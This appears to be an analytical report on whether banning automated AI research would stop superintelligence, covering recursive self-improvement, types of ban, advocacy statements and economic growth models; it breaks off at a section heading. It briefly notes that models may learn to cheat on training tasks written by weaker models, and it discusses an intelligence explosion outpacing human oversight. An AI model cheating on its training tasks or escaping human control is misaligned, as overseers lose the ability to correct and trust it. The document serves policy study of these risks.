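# Whether banning automated AI research closes the main route to superintelligence

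## What a ban on automated AI research would cover, and what it would have to stop

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, code, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable models gave much of this work to the models. Campaigners, some researchers and the UN's human rights chief responded by calling for limits on the practice. They worry about a loop in which an AI system helps build a better one, which can then do better research for the next round, and each round may come sooner than the last. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), and a very fast version of it an intelligence explosion.

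The loop is supposed to lead to superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A system that outdoes every living mathematician but cannot plan a hospital or conduct a negotiation would not qualify. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, sets a slightly lower bar. Its *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Neither definition depends on who does the research. Human researchers with enough chips might build superintelligence without any help from AI, and a ban on automated research would not stop them.

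### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights with a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. First the network predicts the next fragment of text trillions of times, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Further rounds teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the method behind much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training reinforces whatever produced a correct answer.

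Developers work with compute, data and algorithms. Compute is computing power, measured in operations or in chips. A common rule of thumb is that training a standard network takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with a trillion weights and twenty trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Data is the text the model trains on and, increasingly, problems whose answers can be checked. Algorithms determine the shape of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights and the order of the training stages. Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute.

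These multiply. Write C for the compute a developer has and A for the efficiency with which its recipe and data turn compute into capability, and the effective compute is

E = A × C.

A company that doubles its chips (C) and also finds a training recipe twice as efficient (A) has four times as much effective compute. A ban on automated research slows the growth of A, but it does not limit C, and human researchers can keep raising A at their own pace. This remaining path is called human-led scaling.

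Gains in A come from a cycle. A researcher suspects, say, that training on near-duplicate web pages wastes compute (the idea). Someone writes a filter to remove them (the code). The team trains two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text (the experiment), then decides whether the difference between them is real and would hold in a model a thousand times larger (the interpretation). Most ideas fail at some stage of this cycle. The experiments use research compute, the share of a developer's chips that goes to research rather than to serving customers.

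### How much of this AI systems already do

Coding was the first part of AI research to be automated. By mid-2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company's engineers were shipping around eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. Claude's share of the code was above 90 percent in Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

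The rest of the research cycle is also being automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, draws on figures from the companies. The two most telling are in a summary of the paper by GovAI, a research institute. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI systems were completing 26 percent of internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months before. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the company explains that this means Claude can do most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", with humans still supervising. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days.

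These figures, by the companies' own count, measure shares of work rather than shares of progress. Ten thousand lines of flawless code don't advance research if the idea behind them was bad. The models have also looked weakest at having good ideas and knowing when to drop them. Salvaggio recounts an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents questions from human papers that were under submission to a leading machine-learning conference but not yet public, then had the human authors grade the results. The agents built the experimental setups well enough, but they ignored feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed. That is a real limit on the models of that summer, though the rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is a reason not to rely on that limit for long.

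### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

The idea of the loop goes back to at least 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned in a passage that Salvaggio quotes, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

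Good's argument starts with a machine, built by humans, that beats everybody at everything before it designs its first successor. That machine is already superintelligent by any definition, so Good's loop describes what happens after superintelligence and doesn't explain how anyone gets that far. In the version that worries people in 2026, the loop starts earlier, with a system about as good as a human AI researcher, and leads to superintelligence. This is a different claim and needs its own support. In particular, each round of improvement has to offset the growing difficulty of the next, a condition that growth models of the loop make exact.

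According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up the idea in the 2000s and 2010s and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI", a first system just capable enough to start improving itself. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects that the companies are now doing something else. True self-improvement, in Lermen's sense, means that a system sees its own workings and edits them directly. For example, it finds that its working memory is too small and enlarges it. A present-day AI system doing research faces a black box, even when it is studying a copy of itself. It may well know that the memory is too small but not how to fix it. Like human researchers, it has to propose a change, train a model and check the result. This feedback is slower, and the process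 can go wrong, for instance when a new generation of models learns to cheat on training tasks that a less capable generation wrote.

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) that only forbade AI systems to rewrite themselves would cover almost nothing that AI companies do, while a ban that defined the term loosely would cover everything. Fortune found that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others count only full autonomy. In the same article, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have been doing RSI in the loose sense for years, since each generation of models helped write code for the next.

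The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is trying to find a line between routine AI development and recursive self-improvement. It began a project on the subject in August 2026, with the Future of Life Institute as partner and a grant of $875,000, according to the institute's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, examines how to tell the two apart and which configurations call for stronger safeguards in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the project's team writes that developers and researchers broadly agree on the need for a new kind of oversight, with "no consensus on what that should look like".

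### Three strengths of ban

Without an agreed line, the same word can stand for very different laws. Three versions are worth naming.

An *autonomy ban* forbids research loops in which an AI proposes, tests and adopts changes without a human making the decisions. A *delegation ban* also forbids people from handing most of the research tasks to AI systems, even if they direct the work. An *assistance ban* forbids any AI help with AI research, including code autocompletion.

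Suppose a team wants to cut the cost of training its next model. On Monday a researcher gives an AI system a one-paragraph goal. During the week the system reads the laboratory's past results, proposes two hundred changes, writes the code for each, tests them on small models and ranks the six that look most promising. On Friday the researcher reads the ranking and picks two for the big training run. An autonomy ban would allow this, because a human chose which changes to use. A delegation ban would prohibit it, because the AI proposed the changes, wrote the code, ran the experiments and did nearly all the interpreting, while the human supplied only a goal and a choice. An assistance ban would also prohibit it, along with much more limited uses of AI.

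| Who does what | Autonomy ban | Delegation ban | Assistance ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher designs the experiment and writes the code | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Researcher designs the experiment, AI writes the code | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| AI designs and runs two hundred experiments, researcher picks two | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| AI designs, runs and picks, then starts the next round | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

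The autonomy ban does little to slow research. If the AI's part of a round takes eight hours and the researcher's choice takes half an hour, cutting out the researcher would make the loop only about 6 percent faster, so a company that obeys the ban keeps nearly all of the acceleration. The ban would matter more if the AI's part shrank to minutes, but even then the company could have each human approval cover a bigger batch. The ban does ensure that a person has the power to refuse, though that person may not understand two hundred experiments well enough to know when to use it.

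The word "most" makes the delegation ban ambiguous, because a laboratory's compliance depends on what is counted. AI's share of the work at Anthropic passed half some time before May 2026 if measured by lines of code, but was 26 percent in August if measured by the research work that AI does under light supervision. Two inspectors applying the same statute could therefore reach opposite verdicts on a laboratory at the same time.

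A ban on AI assistance would have the clearest boundary but be the most disruptive, since the whole field would have to work as it did in the early 2020s.

Even an assistance ban could miss some of the ways AI speeds up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. A ban on automated AI research closes the software loop. AI systems that design better processors or help to run chip factories would remain lawful unless legislators included them. C would then grow faster, although A would not.

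### Who asks for limits

On 14 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, published an open letter to governments and AI developers. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported his main demands, which were general: he wanted states to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do and to require human rights due diligence. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) led with his warning that the world stood "on the cusp of irreversible change". Neither news report mentioned a request about recursive self-improvement (RSI), but AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other groups ten days after the letter, cites Türk as having already asked companies to limit it. The signatories want governments to limit RSI too, "until it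 can be done safely", with a common threshold verified by independent bodies, because companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits.

The Future of Life Institute signed that statement and followed it with its own. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) repeats a demand it credits to Türk, that countries press companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement (RSI) until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. The institute took a harsher tone in its 18 November statement, in which its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and to push for binding law that would hold its competitors to the same.

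None of this settles which ban they have in mind. The signatories of the September statement evidently do not want an assistance ban, since a threshold implies that some AI help falls below it. Aguirre warns about systems that "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors", which suggests an autonomy ban, but stopping the *drive* towards such systems would also cover a lot of work that humans still direct.

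In October 2025 the institute also launched a call for a wider ban, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence itself until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably (Hardin gives the text). That ban would also cover human-led scaling, one of the routes that a limit on self-improvement leaves open.

The letter that AI company employees published in July 2026 is much milder than these appeals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to stop, or to slow down yet, so a person could sign the letter and still oppose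 all three bans. They argue that society may need more time, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist. Signatories differ on how soon they would use such means. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" and wants coordination to slow it, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

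### Necessity, speed and control

Whether a ban would close the main route to superintelligence involves three separate questions, and people who argue about it often confuse them.

*Necessity* is whether human-led scaling could reach superintelligence at all. If it could, no ban on automated research will prevent superintelligence for good. *Speed* is how much sooner automated researchers would reach it, and this gap is the longest delay the ban itself can cause. *Controllability* is whether a system produced by AI-run research would be harder to understand, test and correct than one that people built step by step.

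The best case for a ban rests on the second and third. Research labour is the one input to AI progress that could jump a thousandfold without new construction. A few thousand people work on frontier AI today. AI systems that match them can be copied, which could add the equivalent of millions more, according to the GovAI summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, and these systems would then help to build better successors. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and their construction is easy to see. Regulators, courts and safety researchers also work at a human pace, and they need to notice a problem before they can act. Chan and co-authors warn that "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close" (quoted in Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). A ban that prevented the jump in labour would keep progress slow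 enough for people to intervene.

The best case against a ban is that it would delay superintelligence somewhat, but would also make medical and scientific advances arrive years later. Up to early 2025 the field advanced very quickly while AI wrote almost none of its code, and the chips that drove much of that advance would keep coming under any of the three bans. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, also argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that humanity will build self-improving AI whatever anyone decides, so careful people should be the ones to build it, and that the same methods could help make AI safer. Clune co-wrote the September paper with twenty-one others, so one can evidently take the explosion seriously and still want to build self-improving AI.

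Other opponents doubt that there is an explosion to prevent. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the evidence from AI-written code shows a helpful technology "rather than 'a great leap'". This objection is in tension with Clune's, because the more AI researchers add, the more progress a ban would sacrifice and the more time it would gain. Most of the disagreement therefore depends on the size of the speed gap, which is an empirical question.

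A ban can be worth having even if superintelligence can be reached without automated research. If, to use invented numbers, AI researchers would reach it in three years and human researchers in twelve, a ban would delay superintelligence by nine years, leaving more time to learn how to test such systems and to decide who should control them. Slower progress would also help testers, who have a chance to find a dangerous fault in a model before its successor exists if a new generation appears once a year, but mostly do not if one appears every three weeks. Even a delay of a year or two could be valuable if the automated route is much harder to control than the human one.

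During those nine years, however, companies would keep buying chips and human researchers would keep finding better algorithms. This would create a compute overhang, a stock of both that would speed progress once the ban ended. If a government lifted the ban in year eight, or a company broke it, the loop would start with better algorithms and far more hardware than in year one, leaving less time to react than if there had been no ban.

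## Growth models of AI improving its own software

How long a ban would delay superintelligence depends on how much faster AIs would do this research than humans, which nobody can measure directly yet. Economists approach the question by treating AI research like any other industry that turns effort into ideas. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last, but better AI also supplies more effort. Progress speeds up if the available effort grows faster than the effort required, and peters out if it doesn't. In the simplest model, the outcome depends on a single number, r.

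### The returns to research effort

Call software efficiency S. It is the A of the formula for effective compute, and it doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. Call the cumulative research input Q, meaning all the effort that has ever gone into improving AI software. The model is

S = Q^r,

in units that make both quantities 1 at the start. The exponent r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times S doubles when Q doubles. The input has to be cumulative because today's software rests on all the work so far, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). A company that doubles its staff overnight does not wake up with software twice as good.

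To double S, researchers have to multiply Q, the total work done so far, by 2^(1/r). That factor is 2.7 at r = 0.7 but only 1.8 at r = 1.2. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before it.

Now let AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so new input arrives twice as fast. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times the work at twice the speed, and therefore

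next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. Doublings slow down when r is lower, and at r = 0.7 each takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before. They speed up when r is above 1, with each taking about 0.89 times as long as the one before at r = 1.2 and about 0.72 times as long at r = 1.9.

If the first doubling of S takes six months and r = 1.2, the next three doublings take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, and the tenth takes about two. After these ten doublings, S has risen a thousandfold in just over three years. With r = 1.9, the same gain takes 21 months, and the tenth doubling takes less than ten days. With r = 0.7, the gain takes 27 years.

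When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink like the terms of a geometric series with a finite sum. In the r = 1.2 example the sum is 55 months, so the equation, taken literally, implies that S becomes infinite at month 55. Economists call this a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes it will happen. The equation has to stop describing AI some time before month 55, and the useful question is how large S gets before it does.

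### The same model under a ban

A delegation ban or an assistance ban cuts the link from S back to research input, so better software no longer brings more researchers. An autonomy ban leaves most of that link in place. With the link cut and a human workforce of constant size, each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, so progress slows whatever the value of r. At r = 1.2, the doublings take 6, then 11, then 19 months.

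The human workforce has grown, however. If it grows at a steady rate g, Q eventually grows at g too, and S grows at r times g. If the workforce doubles every year and r = 1.2, S doubles every ten months for as long as the hiring continues. The table gives the time to a thousandfold gain in S. The first two columns of times assume an initial doubling time of six months.

| r | AI researchers on fixed chips | Fixed human workforce | Human workforce that doubles every year |
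|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 years | about 5,900 years | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | about 200 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | about 42 years | 5.3 years |

Under a ban, software keeps improving but without the acceleration from automated research. At r = 1.2, the ban delays the thousandfold gain by about five years if companies keep hiring at that pace. At r = 0.7, the growing human workforce reaches that gain sooner than automated research would, though this is partly an artefact of the set-up, in which headcount can grow but the number of chips is fixed.

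Yearly doubling is a plausible rate for the recent past. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that research staff at frontier laboratories have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since late 2022. Doubling can't continue for long, though, because three thousand researchers would become nearly a million after 8.3 years. As hiring slows, the figures in the last column move towards those in the column beside it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fields from agriculture to semiconductors also needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. Under a ban, software progress by itself would probably slow down over a decade or two, and more of the overall progress in AI would have to come from the growing stock of chips.

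### The jump and the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI had fully taken over AI research, compared past software gains with the effort behind them, and argued that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate without new chips. Davidson and colleagues give Eth and Davidson's reasonable range for r as 0.5 to 2. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and about 30 percent less time if r is 2. This range makes a software-only intelligence explosion plausible without making it likely, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop accelerates on its own at roughly 50 percent.

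Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated the size of the explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times the research labour. Progress speeds up by less than that because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. From surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, Davidson and Houlden estimated that software progress would initially be between 2 and 32 times faster, with 8 as the middle value.

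After the jump, the loop runs. Here they correct the simple model, in which twice as many researchers always do twice as much. In their version a doubling of the researchers doubles the pace only p times, with a middle value for p of 0.3, so that twice the researchers work about 23 percent faster. The factor between doubling times becomes

2^(p(1/r − 1)).

When p = 1, this is the formula above. When p = 0.3 and r is 1.2, their middle estimate, it equals 0.97, so each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with 11 percent less when p = 1. If r stayed at 1.2 and p at 0.3, software would have to improve a millionfold before the pace of progress doubled.

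They ran the simulation many times, drawing values from their ranges. In about 60 percent of runs, more than three years of AI progress fitted into less than one year. In about 20 percent, more than ten years fitted into one year. A year of progress here means what chips and software together have recently achieved in a year, which is about a tenfold increase in effective compute. They attribute half of that pace to software, so software alone has to make six years of progress at its own recent pace to count as three years of AI progress.

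Davidson and Houlden's results depend on some strong assumptions. They hold the stock of chips fixed, which makes their estimate too low if companies keep buying more. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether a new system is safe, so the estimate is too high if anybody does. Finally, they assume that research labour can replace compute to a moderate degree and that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

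In their model, the explosion ends when software reaches a limit on how good it can get, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software at the start. This estimate combines two gaps. The first AI able to take over research might need a hundred to a million times more training compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning might itself be 4 to 10 factors of ten short of the best possible, since brains see little data and much of it is irrelevant to the job. They acknowledge that this second gap is largely guesswork. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that an explosion would continue past a single tenfold improvement.

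r falls a little with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore starts to slow long before software stops improving. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit.

With the middle values, the initial speed-up matters much more than the feedback loop. An eightfold speed-up held for a year delivers eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of AI progress and passes the three-year mark without any acceleration. Acceleration matters mainly for the more extreme outcomes, in which r is high and the limit is far away. On these numbers, a ban would mostly prevent a sudden, one-off rise in the pace of research, and the case for it doesn't depend on r being above 1.

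Because p is low, a partly enforced ban would slow progress by less than it reduces the number of AI researchers. With p = 0.3, a company that runs a tenth as many AI researchers as it otherwise would loses only about half of its pace, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

### Partial automation

The simulation starts from complete automation, which the companies were still working towards in 2026. Davidson and Houlden also tried a variant in which the boost from AI builds up over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30 percent, but they also gave this variant more favourable values of r and a more distant limit. Later models cover in more detail the period when humans still do part of the work.

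Tadepalli objects to the standard model's treatment of research labour as a single quantity that can be added up across researchers. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as a set of tasks, all of which are necessary, and separates two kinds of AI progress. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a chip can do on those tasks.

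AI can improve by becoming cheaper to run or by learning new tasks, and slow progress on either can hold back the other. If AI becomes cheaper to run but learns no new tasks, the work that only humans can do soon determines the pace. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper, the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more work. Each kind of progress has its own r, and an explosion needs both to exceed 1.

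Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability figure is based on the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs, and on how software and research work divides into short and long tasks. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work still left to humans. In 200,000 random draws of plausible input values, both numbers exceeded 1 in 49 percent of draws, and efficiency was the lower number in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The figure is close to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 50 percent, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same limited data about past efficiency gains.

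The task model can also be used to judge a delegation ban, though Tadepalli does not use it that way. Such a ban limits by law the share of research work AI does, whatever the AI could do. The formula for the human bottleneck then gives a ceiling on research capacity, however many AI researchers the chips can run. With Tadepalli's baseline figure for how well one task can make up for another, a law that keeps AI to a quarter of the work (by human working time) caps research capacity at about twice what the humans would manage alone. The cap is about six times at half of the work and about 370 times at nine tenths. In the model, any of these laws would prevent an explosion, but the last would still allow an enormous jump in research capacity, so much of the ban's effect depends on where legislators set the threshold.

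Some of the loop also runs outside AI laboratories. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, treat the economy as a network in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Let f be the share of labour that AI has taken over in each field. With their rounded estimates of the returns, growth becomes explosive when

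0.5 f(general technology) + f(production) + f(software) + 5 f(chips) > 1.

Complete automation of software research alone gives exactly 1, the threshold. Adding 5 percent automation in each of the other three areas raises the sum to about 1.3. The finished paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), reports a simple simulation with complete automation of software research and 5 percent elsewhere that reaches a singularity within six years. Even if a ban held f(software) at zero, automating a little over a fifth of chip research would be enough to pass the threshold, although the formula doesn't show how many years that slower loop would need.

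Cunningham and colleagues ask how an AI company would know that its own loop had become strong enough to sustain itself. By that they mean that capabilities keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
- the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms, about 6.5 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score
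- the gain in research effort from more capable AI.

Nobody has a good figure for how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, so the paper solves for it. The value has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher must make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to it raised the company's research productivity by that much.

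Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool and they could find no conclusive evidence that AI was speeding up engineers. Over the next 16 points on the index, the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey reached fourfold, or 9 percent a point. The threshold of 15 percent a point would have meant a ninefold gain, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But 9 percent is an average, the gain per point seems to be rising, and the survey dates from April 2026. A company could cross the threshold while its average since 2025 was still well below it.

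Even then, the acceleration might be short-lived. Suppose a training run has two steps that each account for half of the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that step a thousand times cheaper cuts the cost of the whole run only by about half, and progress stalls until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness because AI does best where a program can check the result quickly, which is much easier when making an existing model run faster than when designing a new kind of network.

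### How short a round can get

In the example with r = 1.9, the twentieth doubling takes less than nine hours. The calculation stops matching how AI is made before then, because a new AI model has to finish training before it can do research on the next one.

Ord's theory centres on this delay, and he calls the time one round of the loop takes the *generation time*. It varies a lot with the kind of improvement. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds fit, and no singularity occurs however much each round adds.

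Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each round of improvement. If so, progress would most plausibly begin at the steady exponential rate of human research, then speed up as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a new exponential at machine speed, and finally level off as the system nears some limit.

This is less dramatic than a singularity but should hardly reassure a regulator. If each round took a month and doubled S, the thousandfold gain would take ten months. Ord's argument changes what one should measure, because growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent a month would look like the approach to a singularity but are consistent with growth that never reaches one. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. An autonomy ban would hardly lengthen these times,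 since a half-hour human approval is short compared with the training in each round.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions a different part of the standard model, its implication that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast even with a p of 0.3. In Trammell's counterexample, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of trial and error, and each round can start only after the previous one ends. AI experiments have the same problem, and a million AI researchers would also need a way to avoid duplicating each other's experiments.

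In Trammell's model, methods for dividing and combining the work also improve, and the outcome depends on how fast. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they lag somewhat, an explosion still comes, but more slowly. If they lag further, automation raises the growth rate once, without continuing acceleration. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion, as in the simple model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast these methods improve. AI researchers may start with a large advantage over human teams, because copies can share code and results without years of training.

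### From efficient software to superintelligence

All these models describe growth in some measure of efficiency or research output. Predicting superintelligence from that growth requires an assumption that isn't in the equations.

Forethought states this assumption openly. Its simulation counts software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. A cleverer AI is therefore treated as equivalent to a larger number of less clever ones. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is the kind of equivalence Tadepalli finds implausible in the example of students and Alec Radford. Davidson and Houlden describe the end of the explosion using an estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute might give a thousand times as many copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable.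 By that conversion, 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts become 30 million superintelligent ones. The claim that they would be superintelligent comes from Greenblatt's estimate, and the growth model only estimates how soon the millionfold rise might arrive.

The conversion could fail in several ways. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and Ord points out that unlimited effective compute might not help where answers can't be checked. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. The loop requires only the narrow skill of improving algorithms. An AI could become superhuman at that but remain mediocre at negotiation, if negotiation depends on data that better algorithms can't provide. Some algorithms may also help only in very large training runs, in which case better software would eventually stop producing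 better AI on a fixed stock of chips.

The existing models could also underestimate progress. Ord describes them as something of a lower bound, since at every stage AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. For instance, a narrow system optimizing for a benchmark score might find an algorithm that learns new skills from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues allow that this could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

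Whether progress counts as accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating. Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord shows that the test for a singularity gives the same answer on a wide range of scales. The test for growth that is faster than exponential but short of a singularity can give different answers on those scales. Ord considers this kind of growth more likely than a singularity.

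All of this applies equally to human researchers under a ban. The table's thousandfold gain may be more than superintelligence needs or far less, whoever achieves it. Growth models can help compare how soon human and automated researchers would reach a given level of efficiency, but they cannot show whether superintelligence requires automated research, because they do not estimate the level of efficiency at which superintelligence begins or whether better software and more chips would be enough to reach superintelligence.

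## Estimates of whether computing power limits automated research

In growth models of the software loop, the number of AI researchers can rise while the stock of chips stays fixed. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory had enough chips for forty mid-sized training runs a week (an invented figure), a million AI researchers would still get only forty runs, though they would choose them better than fifty people would, waste fewer on bugs and stop the hopeless ones early. People who accept everything else about the loop disagree over how much this limit matters.

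### Why ideas need experiments

Most research ideas fail, and nobody can reliably identify the good ones without testing them, so developers use most of their research compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the rest went to experimental training that did not feed directly into a public product.

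AI systems that do research need computing power to run as well as to carry out experiments, and some models of the loop count only the first use. Tadepalli's simulation produced an explosion in 49 percent of draws, but it leaves out the compute for experiments, so that figure assumes experiments never become the constraint.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is near zero, the inputs work like taxis and drivers: a firm with ten taxis on the road gains nothing from an eleventh driver. The usual formula for combining two inputs is the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on compute K and research labour L, the pace of progress Y is

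Y = [½ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

in units that make all three quantities 1 at the start.

At σ = 0.5 the inner exponents are both −1, and the formula reduces to

Y = 1 / (½/K + ½/L).

If K stays at 1 and AI researchers increase labour tenfold, Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. With unlimited labour, the second term falls to zero and Y = 1/0.5 = 2, so the pace can at most double. At σ = 2/3, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 4. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling.

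| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | unlimited |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with the 900-fold increase in labour. Depending on σ, that increase doubles the pace of research or multiplies it by 240. With a tenfold increase, the pace depends much less on σ. A company that measures a modest boost from its AI systems today therefore learns little about σ or about what a much larger AI workforce would do.

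### Two answers from one set of data

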